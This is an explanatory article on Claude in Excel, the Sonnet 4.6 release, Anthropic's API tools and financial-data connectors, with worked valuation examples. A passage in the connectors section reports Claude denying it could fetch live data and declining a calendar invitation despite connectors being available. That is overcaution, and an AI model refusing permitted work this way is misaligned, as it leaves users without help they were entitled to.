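# Claude in Excel and the API tools released with Claude Sonnet 4.6

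## What Anthropic released on 17 February 2026

Anthropic, an American AI company, makes a family of AI models called Claude. People use the models through Anthropic's apps, an add-in for Microsoft Excel, or the API, which lets developers' programs send requests to a model and receive answers. On 17 February 2026, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and changed both the add-in and the API.

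Claude in Excel, which Anthropic also calls Claude for Excel, puts Claude in a side panel where it can read and edit the open workbook. On 17 February 2026 it gained one new feature, support for connectors, which link a Claude account to outside services. In its launch post Anthropic named six, all to providers of financial data: S&P Global, LSEG, Daloopa, PitchBook, Moody's and FactSet. An analyst could now ask for a competitor's revenue without leaving the spreadsheet. The feature came with the four paid plans (Pro and Max for individuals, Team and Enterprise for organisations). Connectors already set up in the Claude app worked in Excel straight away. According to Anthropic's help page, *Use Claude in Excel*, this also applied to custom connectors, which are not on Anthropic's list.

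For developers, Anthropic released new versions of its web search tool, which returns search results, and its web fetch tool, which retrieves the full text of a page or PDF. With the new versions, Claude writes and runs code that removes irrelevant parts of the results before Claude reads them. Anthropic calls this dynamic filtering. It is on by default when a developer requests the tool version dated 9 February (`web_search_20260209` or `web_fetch_20260209`) with Sonnet 4.6 or the more expensive Opus 4.6.

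Anthropic also moved five tools from beta to general availability, the stage at which it supports a feature as a regular product. In Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026), a post of the same day, the company described them roughly like this:

- Code execution: Claude runs code in an isolated environment during a conversation, to analyse data or do calculations.
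- Memory: Claude keeps notes in files, and later conversations can draw on them.
- Programmatic tool calling: Claude writes code that calls other tools, and only the code's final output comes back to the model.
- Tool search: Claude looks up a tool in a large library when a task needs it, so the developer doesn't have to load every tool's description at the start.
- Tool use examples: the developer adds sample calls to a tool's description, and Claude makes fewer mistakes in filling in the inputs.

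The launch post lists five tools, but six is probably the better count. Web fetch also left beta that day, according to Anthropic's changelog for developers, *Claude Platform release notes*, and the news site SiliconANGLE (2026) also lists it. The changelog includes a price change that isn't in the launch post. Code execution became free when used with web search or web fetch.

### Sonnet 4.6 and its price

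Sonnet is the middle line of Claude models, and Opus was the stronger line at the time. On the day of its release, Sonnet 4.6 became the default model for Free and Pro users in the Claude app and in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for giving Claude longer jobs on a folder of files. Anthropic bills API use by the token, a small unit of text. Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 per million input tokens, which the model reads, and $15 per million output tokens, which it writes. These were the same prices as Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6, released twelve days earlier, cost $5 and $25, so Sonnet 4.6 was 40% cheaper per token.

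Anthropic said Sonnet 4.6 would be good enough for many more people because it could do work that used to need an Opus model, including office tasks. It based this partly on preference tests in Claude Code, its programming tool, where early users preferred Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 4.5 about 70% of the time and to the older Opus 4.5 59% of the time. These figures are weak evidence about spreadsheets because the users were writing software and Anthropic ran the comparison itself. Anthropic still recommended Opus 4.6 for the hardest reasoning, and users of the Excel add-in could switch between it and Sonnet 4.6.

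Anthropic replaced Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026 and then with Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, but the API still served Sonnet 4.6 in November.

### The basic concepts in one office task

Suppose an analyst at a retail company has a workbook of store sales with 5,000 rows and ten columns. The analyst wants to know how the company's profit margin compares with a competitor's.

Claude reads the sheet as tokens, which are often parts of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives a rule of thumb of 3.5 English characters per token. If the cells average seven characters, the sheet has 350,000 characters, or about 100,000 tokens. This is a rough figure, since numbers and formulas split into tokens differently from English prose.

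The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once. It has to hold the analyst's question, the earlier conversation, whatever part of the sheet Claude has loaded, and the answer Claude is writing. Most Claude models in February 2026 had a standard window of 200,000 tokens, so the whole sheet would take up half of it. Sonnet 4.6 offered a one-million-token window in beta.

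The competitor's margin isn't in the workbook, so Claude has to look it up. A model on its own only produces text, so to act outside the conversation it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives the inputs. A call to fetch a web page, for instance, contains the name `web_fetch` and the page's address. Another program carries out the request and puts the result into the context window, where Claude can read it. Claude reads a range of cells the same way.

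If the analyst's employer subscribes to a financial data service, the figure can come from there through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to outside data and programs. The data service builds one interface, and any application that supports the standard can use it. Anthropic compares MCP to a USB-C port. A connector is one MCP link in the analyst's Claude account.

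The figure may instead be in the competitor's annual report, a 500-kilobyte PDF. Anthropic's guide to the web fetch tool puts a PDF of that size at about 125,000 tokens. Together with the sheet, that makes 225,000 tokens, more than the standard context window holds. But the analyst needs perhaps two paragraphs of the report, so Claude can write a short program that searches the text for the margin figures and passes on only the passages around them. The program runs in a container, a computing environment isolated from the analyst's machine. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* covers what Claude can do there, including running Python and working with files.

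The difference between beta and general availability matters if the employer likes the answer and has a developer build a program that repeats the comparison every Monday through the API. Anthropic's *Features overview* defines a beta feature as one that may change a good deal or disappear, and that Anthropic doesn't guarantee for ongoing production use. The developer also has to add a beta header to each request, an extra line that names the experimental feature (Anthropic's *Beta headers* gives the format). A generally available feature is stable and needs no beta header, and Anthropic supports it fully. Anthropic assigns these labels separately for each cloud platform. The same overview lists code execution as generally available on Anthropic's own API but still in beta on Microsoft Foundry, so a company that buys Claude through Microsoft can't assume that the February announcement applied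 to it.

### Why the context window matters to both groups

The Excel connector and the web search filter are related because large sheets and web pages take up space in the same context window. According to Anthropic's guide to web fetch, an average web page uses about 2,500 tokens and a long page of documentation uses about 25,000. A research task that opens ten long pages therefore uses about 250,000 tokens, as many as two and a half of the analyst's sheets. Tool descriptions also take up space, even before Claude calls any of the tools.

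Each new question goes to the model along with everything that came before it, so the developer pays for the text in the window again every time. At Sonnet 4.6's price, reading the analyst's sheet once costs 30 cents. Five questions cost $1.50 for the sheet alone, unless the developer uses caching, which makes repeated text cheaper. Reading is often the larger part of the bill. In a sample response in the web fetch guide, Claude reads 25,039 tokens to analyse one article and writes 931. With Sonnet 4.6, that would be about 7.5 cents for the reading and 1.4 cents for the writing. People who use the Excel add-in don't pay by the token, but their work in it counts toward their plan's usage limits.

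The model also becomes less accurate and less able to recall what it has read as the number of tokens grows, an effect that Anthropic's *Context windows* calls "context rot". This seems to conflict slightly with the launch post, where Anthropic wrote that Sonnet 4.6 "reasons effectively across all that context", meaning the full million tokens. Both could be true if the new model loses less accuracy than older ones did. It would still be a mistake to treat the bigger window as a solution, because although the sheet and the annual report fit together, the analyst relies on Claude to find two paragraphs among 225,000 tokens.

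Most of the API changes keep text out of the context window. Dynamic filtering does this for web pages, programmatic tool calling for the intermediate results of other tools, and tool search for tool descriptions. Memory moves notes into files. Tool use examples lengthen each tool description in exchange for fewer faulty calls. The Excel connectors also add text, because every figure from a data provider has to enter the window before Claude can use it. The Excel add-in itself uses programmatic tool calling to handle sheets with thousands of rows.

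### What was new and what came earlier

Developers could use all of the API tools before 17 February, most of them in beta. The oldest had been available for nine months.

| API tool | First release | Change on 17 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 7 May 2025 | New version with dynamic filtering |
| Code execution | 22 May 2025 | Out of beta; free with web search or web fetch |
| Web fetch | 10 September 2025 | Out of beta; new version with dynamic filtering |
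| Memory | 29 September 2025 | Out of beta |
| Programmatic tool calling | 24 November 2025 | Out of beta |
| Tool search | 24 November 2025 | Out of beta |
| Tool use examples | November 2025 | Out of beta |

The last three spent less than three months in beta, while code execution spent almost nine. Its first version ran only Python, and in September 2025 Anthropic replaced it with one that could run system commands and edit files directly. The new capability on 17 February was filtering web results with Anthropic's own built-in tools. The million-token window stayed in beta until 13 March, when *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announced its general release and the end of the surcharge on very long requests.

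The data connectors weren't new either. Anthropic had connected Claude to S&P Capital IQ, Daloopa and PitchBook in July 2025, and it added LSEG and Moody's that October. So at least five of the six providers in the February announcement were already familiar to people who used the Claude app. The February release added access to their data inside Excel.

The add-in dates from the same October expansion. Anthropic released it as a research preview, an early form of beta, for customers on the Max, Team and Enterprise plans. There was a waitlist, and the company wanted feedback from 1,000 initial users before admitting more. On 24 November, it opened the beta to everyone on those three plans and added support for pivot tables (Excel's summary tables), charts and file uploads, according to the *Release notes* for its apps. Pro subscribers, who pay less, got the add-in in January 2026. The news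 site The Decoder added the Pro rollout on 24 January to its October article, *Anthropic opens Claude's improved Excel integration to all Pro subscribers* (2025).

Anthropic released the editing tools on 5 February, together with Opus 4.6. People sometimes attribute them to the Sonnet release because the help page showed both sets of changes under one "What's new" heading. Anthropic's *Advancing finance with Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) lists pivot table editing, chart changes, conditional formatting (colouring cells by rule), sorting and filtering, data validation such as dropdown lists, and formatting for finance work. Pivot tables and charts were already on the November list, but the February update let Claude rearrange an existing pivot table or correct the axes and labels of an existing chart. The same post also lists automatic summaries of long conversations and dragging in several files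 at once as improvements, but The Decoder had described both in January.

The connectors were therefore the add-in's only new function on 17 February, though users could also choose Sonnet 4.6 as a second model. The add-in stayed in beta when the API tools left it that day. Anthropic made the add-in generally available later in 2026, announcing in *Collaborate with Claude across Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook* that the Excel, PowerPoint and Word versions were ready for regular use.

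## Working on a workbook with the Excel add-in

Suppose the retail analyst also wants to know what the competitor is worth. The workbook now has two sheets, the sales table with 5,000 rows and a small sheet called Valuation with these invented figures.

| Cell | Meaning | Content | What Excel shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Cash flow in the last forecast year, in $ millions | 100 | 100 |
| B2 | Yearly growth after that (g) | 2% | 2% |
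| B3 | Discount rate (r) | 10% | 10% |
| B4 | Terminal value | =B1*(1+B2)/(B3-B2) | 1,275 |

Terminal value is the worth of all the cash a company will produce after the last year of a forecast. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return investors want. Cash flow grows at a yearly rate g, so each year's is (1 + g) times the previous year's, but each extra year of waiting divides its worth by (1 + r). Adding up this endless series gives the formula in B4, cash flow × (1 + g) / (r − g), as long as g is lower than r.

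The analyst opens Claude's panel and types "Raise long-term growth to 3% and show me the effect on terminal value."

### From the prompt to the edited cell

Pluto Security, which sells security for AI tools, watched the add-in's network traffic in 2026. The first message to Anthropic contains the prompt, the earlier conversation, the list of tools Claude can call and a description of the workbook. In Excel, that description gives only the sheet names and the number of rows and columns, so at this point Claude has the name of a sheet called Valuation but not the contents of its cell B2.

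Claude then requests the cells it needs with a tool call, `get_range_as_csv`, and the add-in returns them as comma-separated text. The Valuation sheet takes up a few dozen tokens. The sales table would take up about 100,000, but Claude doesn't need it for this question. If a user asks what 47 times 23 is while a confidential workbook is open, no cell contents leave the computer, according to Pluto Security. Claude for Word sends the entire document with the same question. Pluto Security examined the add-ins after their general release in May, so the February beta may have worked a little differently.

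Reading on demand saves tokens, but Claude can miss things. If the workbook has a second growth rate on a sheet that Claude never opens, the answer won't account for it. The analyst can reduce this risk by naming the sheet and the cells in the prompt.

Some questions do need the whole sales table, such as which stores lost money in every quarter. For these, the add-in can use programmatic tool calling, in which code processes the rows and Claude reads only the result. *Introducing Advanced Tool Use on the Claude Developer Platform*, a summary of a post Anthropic published in November 2025, names the add-in as a real application of the technique. The summary gives no row limit or error rate, so users can learn from it how the add-in handles large tables but not how accurate it is.

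Once Claude has the cells, it either answers or makes an edit. Its answers contain cell references that the user can click to go to those cells. It makes edits through Office JS, Microsoft's programming interface for add-ins. Anthropic's *dcf-model* skill, a set of instructions that Claude loads when valuing a company from its future cash flows, shows what such an edit looks like. The code `range.formulas = [["=D19*(1+$B$8)"]]` puts a formula into a cell, and Excel calculates the result. Setting `range.values` instead puts in a fixed number. The two cells may look the same on the sheet, but the terminal value example below shows why the difference between a formula and a fixed number matters.

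The add-in can't search for other files. In February, Claude could read only the open workbook. Since March, it has also been able to work with other open Office files. Anthropic's *Work across M365 apps* says the user still has to open and close them.

### Computer use and file upload

In the computer use section of the launch post for Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic wrote that early users were seeing human-level capability in tasks like "navigating a complex spreadsheet". In computer use, the model sees the screen and works with a mouse and keyboard, as a person would. Through the Excel add-in, Claude gets the cells as text and writes to them by address, so it doesn't have to find or click them on a screen. The claim is therefore weak evidence of how well the add-in works. It's also only a report from early users, and Anthropic added that the model still lagged behind the most skilled people at using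 computers.

Anthropic brought computer use to Claude Cowork and Claude Code on 23 March 2026, as a research preview for Pro and Max subscribers. According to Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026), Claude tries more precise tools such as connectors before falling back on the screen. Anthropic warns that working through the screen is slower, that the computer has to stay awake, and that complex jobs sometimes need a second try. It also advises against using the feature on apps with sensitive financial or health data. Computer use makes most sense for software such as an old accounting program that has no connector, where the alternative is copying figures by hand.

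The analyst could also upload the workbook to the Claude app, where Claude has been able to create and edit spreadsheets since September 2025. The feature became generally available on paid plans that October (Anthropic, *Claude can now create and edit files*, 2025). Each file can be up to 30 megabytes, according to Anthropic. Claude edits a copy with code, and the user downloads the result. This is a good way to turn PDFs or CSV files into a new workbook, or to run an analysis that needs Python. It also helps people whose version of Excel can't run the add-in.

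Uploading works less well for an existing spreadsheet model, because Excel isn't running to recalculate the formulas. Claude often edits these files with openpyxl, a Python library that saves formulas without their calculated results. The copy of Anthropic's spreadsheet skill on the documentation site Mintlify therefore includes a script that recalculates the workbook in LibreOffice, a free office program, and scans every cell for errors.

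*Using Claude Cowork with Excel*, a post on the Mac Power Users forum, describes some other pitfalls. Excel adjusts references to the cells that move when a person inserts a row, but openpyxl doesn't, so a named range can end up pointing at the wrong cells when Cowork uses openpyxl to insert one. Cowork can also corrupt a macro-enabled workbook by saving it as the wrong file type. This is one user's account, but the problem with inserted rows follows from how openpyxl works. The add-in is the better choice for changing one assumption in a live model.

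### Installing the add-in and asking a first question

An individual user clicks "Get it now" on Microsoft's marketplace, opens Excel, starts the add-in from the add-ins menu (under Home on Windows and Tools on a Mac) and signs in with a Claude account. After that, the user can open the panel with Control+Alt+C on Windows or Control+Option+C on a Mac, according to Anthropic's early 2026 help page *Claude in Excel*.

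A company's administrator can install the add-in for everyone through the Microsoft 365 Admin Center. If the company blocks Microsoft's Office Store, the administrator has to upload a configuration file from Anthropic instead. The name to search for has changed from "Claude by Anthropic for Excel" to "Claude for Microsoft 365", which may confuse anyone following older instructions.

Anthropic's December 2026 documentation lists three supported versions: Excel on the web, Excel for Windows with a Microsoft 365 subscription (build 16.0.13127.20296 or later), and Excel for Mac 16.46 or later. The add-in doesn't run on Android or on the one-time-purchase editions of Excel 2016 and 2019. In June, Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* listed Excel on iPad as supported, but the December documentation lists it as unsupported because it lacks a component the add-in needs.

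A question is a good first task because Claude can answer it without changing the workbook. If the analyst asks "Which cells feed into the terminal value in B4?", the answer should link to B1, B2 and B3. If B2 is missing, someone may have typed the growth rate straight into the formula, which the analyst should check before changing B2. The links show which cells Claude is referring to, but Claude can still misunderstand a cell it has read, so it's worth clicking each link when the number is important.

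### Changing an assumption

To raise long-term growth to 3%, Claude only has to change B2. Excel then recalculates the terminal value in B4 as 100 × 1.03 / 0.07, or about 1,471, which is 15% higher than at 2% growth.

Claude could also produce the same number the wrong way, by working out the answer itself and typing 1471 into B4. Or it could write a formula with the new growth rate inside it, `=B1*1.03/(B3-0.03)`. All three versions show 1,471 today. They give different results when someone changes an input later:

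| What Claude does | Now | If r rises to 11% | If g goes back to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes B2 to 3% and leaves B4 alone | 1,471 | 1,288 | 1,275 |
| Types 1471 into B4 | 1,471 | 1,471 | 1,471 |
| Puts 1.03 and 0.03 into the formula in B4 | 1,471 | 1,288 | 1,471 |

With the typed number, the terminal value is 14% too high when the discount rate is 11%. According to Anthropic's valuation skill, the terminal value should normally make up 50–70% of a company's total value. At 60%, the valuation would be almost 9% too high, and Excel wouldn't show an error. The half-typed formula is harder to catch because it responds correctly to the discount rate and fails only when someone changes the growth rate.

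The skill has a rule against this, which Anthropic marks as non-negotiable. Claude may type in historical figures, assumptions such as growth rates, and current market data such as a share price. Every cell calculated from these must contain a live formula. The emphasis suggests that Claude makes this mistake without the rule, though the skill doesn't give figures on how often. The rule wasn't available in February 2026 because Anthropic didn't add skills to the add-in until March. The analyst could still write a more careful prompt, such as "Change B2 to 3% and don't replace any formulas with numbers."

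There are several ways to check the result:

- Select B4 and look at the formula bar. If it shows 1471, Claude has typed in the number.
- Change r to 11% and see whether B4 moves to 1,288. Undo that, then change g to 2% and see whether B4 goes back to 1,275.
- In a larger workbook, use Excel's Go To Special command to select all the typed-in constants. Any that sit among calculated results are suspicious.
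- Ask Claude to find typed-in numbers that should be formulas.

The last check is quick, but the model that made the mistake may also miss it. The second check is the most reliable for a single result, because it tests what the cell does and would catch both bad edits in the table.

### Building from a template

Claude can also fill in a template. In February, Anthropic suggested, for example, asking it to fill a valuation template with data from an uploaded 10-K, the annual report that American listed companies file with their regulator. There are many more chances to make a mistake in this task than in changing one cell, and later steps depend on earlier ones.

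The valuation skill therefore instructs Claude to build the model in stages. Claude should show the user the raw figures, then the revenue forecast, the cash flows, the discount rate and the resulting value, waiting for confirmation after each. The user can then catch a wrong profit margin before Claude uses it in later calculations. Claude should also attach a comment to each typed-in figure with its source and date. A user can ask for the confirmation steps and source comments in an ordinary prompt, without the skill.

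Valuation templates often end with a sensitivity table, which shows the result for a range of assumptions. Excel has a built-in feature for this, the data table, but the add-in doesn't support it. Anthropic's workaround is to write an ordinary formula in every cell of the grid. For the analyst's model, a small version would look like this:

| | g = 2% | g = 3% | g = 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 9% | 1,457 | 1,717 | 2,080 |
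| r = 10% | 1,275 | 1,471 | 1,733 |
| r = 11% | 1,133 | 1,288 | 1,486 |

The grid needs an odd number of rows and columns so that the model's current assumptions fall in the middle. The middle cell must then match the terminal value in B4, which is an easy way to check the formulas. The grid also shows how much the terminal value depends on the two rates. The highest value is almost twice the lowest, although neither rate moves more than one point from the middle.

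A full valuation has three such grids with 25 cells each, so Claude writes 75 formulas. In the skill's text, the formulas take their rates from the grid's headings, but its sample code puts the numbers directly into the formulas. If the numbers are in the formulas, the grid won't change when someone edits a heading. An analyst can check for this by changing one heading and seeing whether the values in its row or column change.

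Since March 2026, the add-in has included ready-made skills for common finance templates, data cleaning and model auditing. Anthropic's *Advancing Claude for Excel and PowerPoint* also describes instructions that apply to every conversation in the add-in. One example, which would be a sensible default for this analyst, is to flag cells that refer to typed-in assumptions.

### Tracing an error

Suppose a colleague enters 3% as the discount rate by mistake. The denominator in B4's formula becomes zero, so Excel shows #DIV/0!. The analyst can ask Claude, "Why is B4 returning #DIV/0!?" Claude can read the formula, trace it to B2 and B3, and find that the two rates are equal. The analyst should correct the discount rate. If Claude suggests wrapping the formula in IFERROR, which replaces errors with something else, the analyst should refuse because that would hide the error and leave the rate wrong.

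Many mistakes don't cause an error message. With a discount rate of 2% and growth of 3%, B4 shows −10,300, which is nonsense, but Excel doesn't flag it because it is a valid number. Tessl's *audit-xls*, a copy of Anthropic's skill for auditing spreadsheets, lists other cases, such as a sum that leaves out the last row, thousands mixed with millions, and a formula that differs from its neighbours. It calls values typed over formulas the most common source of silent bugs.

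The audit can cover a selection, a sheet or the whole workbook. For a whole financial model, Claude also checks that the accounts agree with each other, for example that assets equal liabilities plus equity in every period. Claude lists each problem in a table with its location, severity and a suggested fix. It isn't supposed to change anything until the user asks. This is a good rule for any audit prompt, since some odd-looking cells are deliberate and Claude may not know why.

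### Reviewing the changes

In February 2026, Anthropic told users that Claude highlighted every cell it updated and added explanatory comments. In the terminal value example, the highlight should be on B2. If B4 is highlighted too, Claude has written to a cell that should have updated by itself. Highlighting can't replace a full review, because changing one input can alter hundreds of other cells that Claude never touched.

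Users could also turn on a log in the settings. Claude then added a sheet called "Claude Log" and recorded its actions there after each turn. This helps most in long sessions, because the log stays intact in the workbook when the add-in summarises the conversation to make room in the context window. The Decoder warned in January that this kind of compression makes errors more likely.

Claude also warns the user before overwriting existing data. Both the correct edit, which replaces the 2% in B2, and the wrong edit, which replaces the formula in B4, would trigger this warning, so the analyst has to check which cell will change before agreeing. If the analyst has already agreed to the wrong edit, Excel's normal undo function can reverse it.

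Anthropic has changed the documentation since February. In June, it still described the highlighting, the log sheet and undo. In December, it described the clickable references and the overwrite warning but didn't mention highlighting or the log. *Claude for Microsoft 365*, Anthropic's marketplace listing for the add-in, says that Claude "tracks every cell it changes", so some form of tracking probably still exists. Users who depend on it can test it on an unimportant file first.

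The December documentation recommends starting with a trusted copy of the workbook before a large edit. Keeping the original also lets the analyst compare the two versions afterwards, even if Claude hasn't marked every change. During the beta, Anthropic advised against sending clients final work without human review, and against relying on Claude for audit-critical calculations without checking them. It kept both warnings after the general release.

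### Supported and unsupported functions

*Claude for Excel*, Anthropic's first help page for the add-in, listed six unsupported functions in October 2025. Anthropic added support for three of them within four months, and the other three were still on the list in December 2026.

| Excel function | October 2025 | January 2026 | February 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot tables | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
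| Conditional formatting | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Data validation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Data tables | No | No | No | No |
| Macros | No | No | No | No |
| VBA | No | No | No | No |

"Data table" here means only Excel's what-if feature. Claude can sort, filter and edit ordinary tables of data. The grid of formulas can replace a what-if table for most purposes.

There's no such workaround for macros, the small programs that automate steps in Excel, or for VBA, the language people write them in. The add-in does accept .xlsm files, the format for workbooks with macros, so Claude can read and edit their cells. But if a macro calculates some of the figures, Claude can't check those from the formulas alone. Tessl's copy of the audit skill includes an instruction for Claude to point these figures out, and someone who knows the macro then has to check them.

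## Bringing financial data into Excel

To add a figure from outside the workbook, an analyst would normally open a data provider's program, find the company and copy the number across. With a connector, the analyst can instead type "Get last year's EBITDA for this company from FactSet and put it in C5", and Claude looks it up. EBITDA is earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, a rough measure of what a company earns from its operations.

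Bringing financial data directly into Excel saves time, but it also removes a check that people hardly notice they make. The provider's own screen shows the company's full name, the currency and the year next to the figure, while an Excel cell might show only 1,000.

### The path of a connector call

If a company has a shared Claude plan, an account owner must first enable the connector for everyone, as PitchBook's *Help* and Kensho's *Claude Remote MCP Integration* explain. (Kensho is the part of S&P Global that built S&P Global's connector.) Each user then does a one-time setup in their Claude account, clicking "Connect" and signing in with a login from the data provider. The connector then appears in Excel under the + button below the chat box, according to Anthropic's *Connectors and Skills*.

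When a user asks the add-in for a company's EBITDA, Claude can use the connector's tools as well as its usual ones. It picks a connector tool and fills in parameters such as the company, measure and period. The call goes through Anthropic's proxy server to the data provider, which checks what data the customer has paid for. The provider then returns the figure, and Claude puts it in the cell.

Pluto Security found the proxy in the add-in's traffic. The provider receives the tool call but not the analyst's question. According to Kensho's *Frequently Asked Questions*, S&P Global sees only the data request. A request for one company's accounts still shows which company the analyst is looking at.

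Claude may need several tool calls to answer one question. *Daloopa*, a listing in Anthropic's connector directory, names three tools: `discover_companies`, `discover_company_series` and `get_company_fundamentals`. Judging by the names, Claude finds the company, then the right series of figures, then the figures. If it picks the wrong company in the first call, the other two can run without error and still return the wrong number. With PitchBook's connector, users have to approve each call by default. They can switch this to "Always allow", but it's better to wait until Claude has picked the right tools a few times.

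Claude may also deny that it can fetch the data. Pluto Security found that Anthropic told Claude, in its standing instructions for the Excel add-in, that it couldn't connect to "external APIs or live data feeds", even though the same request included the user's connectors. In the PowerPoint add-in, which had the same instructions, Claude declined to send a calendar invitation until the user mentioned the calendar connector. An analyst can avoid some of this by naming the provider in the first prompt. A sample prompt in Anthropic's *Daloopa* material names the companies, the measures and the period, and ends with "Use Daloopa data and provide hyperlinks".

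Turning on only the connectors a task needs also helps. FactSet and PitchBook have 23 tools each, LSEG (the London Stock Exchange Group) has 20 and Moody's has 15, so Claude has 81 tools to choose from when all four are on. In *The hidden economics of AI agents*, Emily Prince, who runs analytics and AI at LSEG, includes the tools a model considers among the costs of this kind of work.

Some companies run the add-in without Claude accounts, through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry or their own gateway. In July 2026 Anthropic still warned that connectors might not be available in these setups. By November, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude for M365 with third-party platforms*, an administrator could set up specific data servers, but users had no directory to choose from and couldn't add their own. The calls also go directly from the user's computer to the provider instead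 of through Anthropic's proxy.

### Which provider for which question

S&P Global, FactSet and Daloopa can all supply a listed company's revenue, so the six providers overlap a good deal.

S&P Global's connector covers company accounts, market data, earnings call transcripts and mergers, according to Kensho's *Overview*. In 2026 Kensho added analysts' estimates and the accounts of more than 12 million private companies. Users have to name the companies they want data on, and Kensho refers people with broad industry questions to other S&P products. FactSet launched its MCP server in December 2025, according to A-Team Insight. Anthropic's *FactSet AI-Ready Data* lists tools for a wide range of data, including prices, accounts, estimates, ownership, supply chains and revenue by region. Daloopa is narrower, covering about 6,000 listed companies, but it links every figure to the filing or presentation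 it came from.

PitchBook specialises in private companies and the funds that invest in them. Moody's covers credit, meaning how likely a borrower is to repay. Anthropic's *Moody's Credit MCP* lists Moody's ratings and research, company ownership and expected default rates. LSEG is strongest on markets, and Anthropic's *LSEG* lists tools for bonds, currencies, swaps, options and interest rate curves, as well as company accounts and news.

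| The analyst's question | Provider to try first |
|---|---|
| What was this listed retailer's revenue, and where did it report the figure? | Daloopa |
| How do ten listed retailers compare on past results and estimates? | S&P Global or FactSet |
| Who invested in this private chain, and on what terms? | PitchBook |
| Could this supplier default on its debts? | Moody's |
| What five-year interest rate does the market imply today? | LSEG |

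The lists of available data don't always agree, so an analyst should try one query before planning work around a dataset. Prince's *Supercharge Claude's financial skills with LSEG data* describes Claude getting share prices through LSEG's connector for a company valuation, but in mid-2026, LSEG's *Trusted Financial Data for AI* still listed historical share prices as a planned addition. In August 2026, PitchBook's owner, Morningstar, told investors in *How are PitchBook Model Context Protocol (MCP) Connectors monetized today* that PitchBook's valuation estimates were available only on its own platform. Yet by December, Anthropic's *PitchBook Premium* listed a tool called `pitchbook_get_valuation_estimates`.

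### Paying for the data

A paid Claude plan includes the connectors but generally not the data they connect to. PitchBook requires a PitchBook licence, which can be a trial, and LSEG requires an existing data subscription and separate access to its MCP server. S&P's data is available only to Claude users who subscribe to S&P, as Bloomberg Law's *S&P Global Integrates Data Into Anthropic's New AI Offering* (2025) reported when the partnership began.

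Even an existing subscription may not be enough to use a connector. Kensho gives S&P customers a separate login for its connector and asks them to email about trials and prices. S&P Global (2026) also warns people who use the same data in ChatGPT that this login is different from the one for Capital IQ, S&P's main research platform. For FactSet, the clearest statements come from other AI companies that connect to it. Unique AI's *FactSet MCP Server Connection Guide* tells customers to confirm that their FactSet contract includes MCP access. According to Morales, in *Connecting Perplexity with FactSet*, the standard FactSet Workstation doesn't include that access by default.

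The terms are less explicit for the other two. Daloopa has users log in and authorise access to their Daloopa data, which implies that they need an account. Moody's sells its connector on Amazon's cloud marketplace, according to AWS's *Moody's Credit MCP*, so a company will probably need a contract.

PitchBook subscribers paid nothing extra for the connector in August 2026, though Morningstar said it could charge for it later. Morningstar was also testing "connector-only" seats, which still required the customer to hold at least one full licence. So most analysts will use whichever provider their employer already pays for. An analyst with no licence can upload a company's annual report instead.

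### What LSEG means by "deterministic"

LSEG sells calculations as well as data. As Prince argues in *AI-ready financial intelligence, native in Excel & PowerPoint supported by LSEG* (2026), companies that use AI in finance have to decide what the model may infer and what a program should compute. A bond's price has only one right answer for a given method and set of inputs, while there are many acceptable ways to summarise an earnings call.

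A bond that pays $5 in a year and $105 in two years is worth 5/1.04 + 105/1.04², or $101.89, if investors want a yearly return of 4%. A language model that writes out the answer without running any code may get this slightly wrong, or give different answers on different attempts. With LSEG's `bond_price` tool, Claude only has to specify the bond, and LSEG's program calculates the price on LSEG's servers and returns it. The calculation is deterministic, which means that the same inputs always give the same result. This matters more for an option or a mortgage bond, where the calculation is much longer and an analyst couldn't easily check it by hand.

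The guarantee applies only after Claude has chosen the inputs. If Claude uses a 5% return for the bond above, it will get the same wrong answer, exactly $100, every time. Prince's claim that LSEG's data makes AI "financially correct" therefore goes too far. A price can also change between two identical requests because the market has moved, so an analyst who wants to reproduce it needs the date and time.

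S&P Global uses the same word for the simpler task of looking up a stored figure. Kensho's *Financial intelligence that speaks your language* promises "Same question, same answer, every time." That is true of the data request, but the analyst asks the question in English, and Claude could turn the same question into a different request next week. Kensho acknowledges in its FAQ that accuracy depends on the model.

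Excel is also deterministic, so for a simple ratio it is best to have Claude fetch the two inputs and an ordinary formula divide them.

### One peer and two valuations

Suppose the analyst's employer wants to buy a smaller retail chain with EBITDA of 300. (The figures in this example are invented and are in millions of dollars unless otherwise noted.) One way to value the chain is to compare it with a peer, a similar company whose shares trade on the stock market. The analyst divides the peer's enterprise value (roughly the value of its shares plus its debt minus its cash) by its EBITDA to get a multiple. Multiplying the chain's EBITDA by that multiple gives an estimate of what the chain is worth.

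The peer has an enterprise value of 12,000. One provider reports its EBITDA as 1,000, and another reports an adjusted EBITDA of 1,200.

- With 1,000, the multiple is 12,000 / 1,000 = 12.0, and the target is worth 12.0 × 300 = 3,600.
- With 1,200, the multiple is 12,000 / 1,200 = 10.0, and the target is worth 10.0 × 300 = 3,000.

The employer could overpay by $600 million, or lose the deal by bidding too little, even though both providers may have reported the peer correctly. American accounting rules don't define EBITDA, as Financial Modeling Prep notes in its guide to the term. "Adjusted" usually means someone has left out costs they consider unusual. Here, the peer might have spent 200 on closing shops.

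To use the multiple of 10.0, the analyst also needs the target's adjusted EBITDA. If the target also closed shops, its adjusted figure might be 360, and 10.0 × 360 is 3,600 again, so mixing the two definitions caused the whole gap. If the target had no unusual costs, its EBITDA is 300 under both definitions and the gap is real. No data provider can settle whether the peer will keep closing shops, so the analyst then has to judge that.

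Other mix-ups can be just as harmful. The correct value in this table is 3,600, and each of the other rows has one mistake.

| Mistake | Peer's EBITDA | Multiple | Target's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 12.0 | 3,600 |
| Adjusted for the peer, unadjusted for the target | 1,200 | 10.0 | 3,000 |
| Wrong year | 900 | 13.3 | 4,000 |
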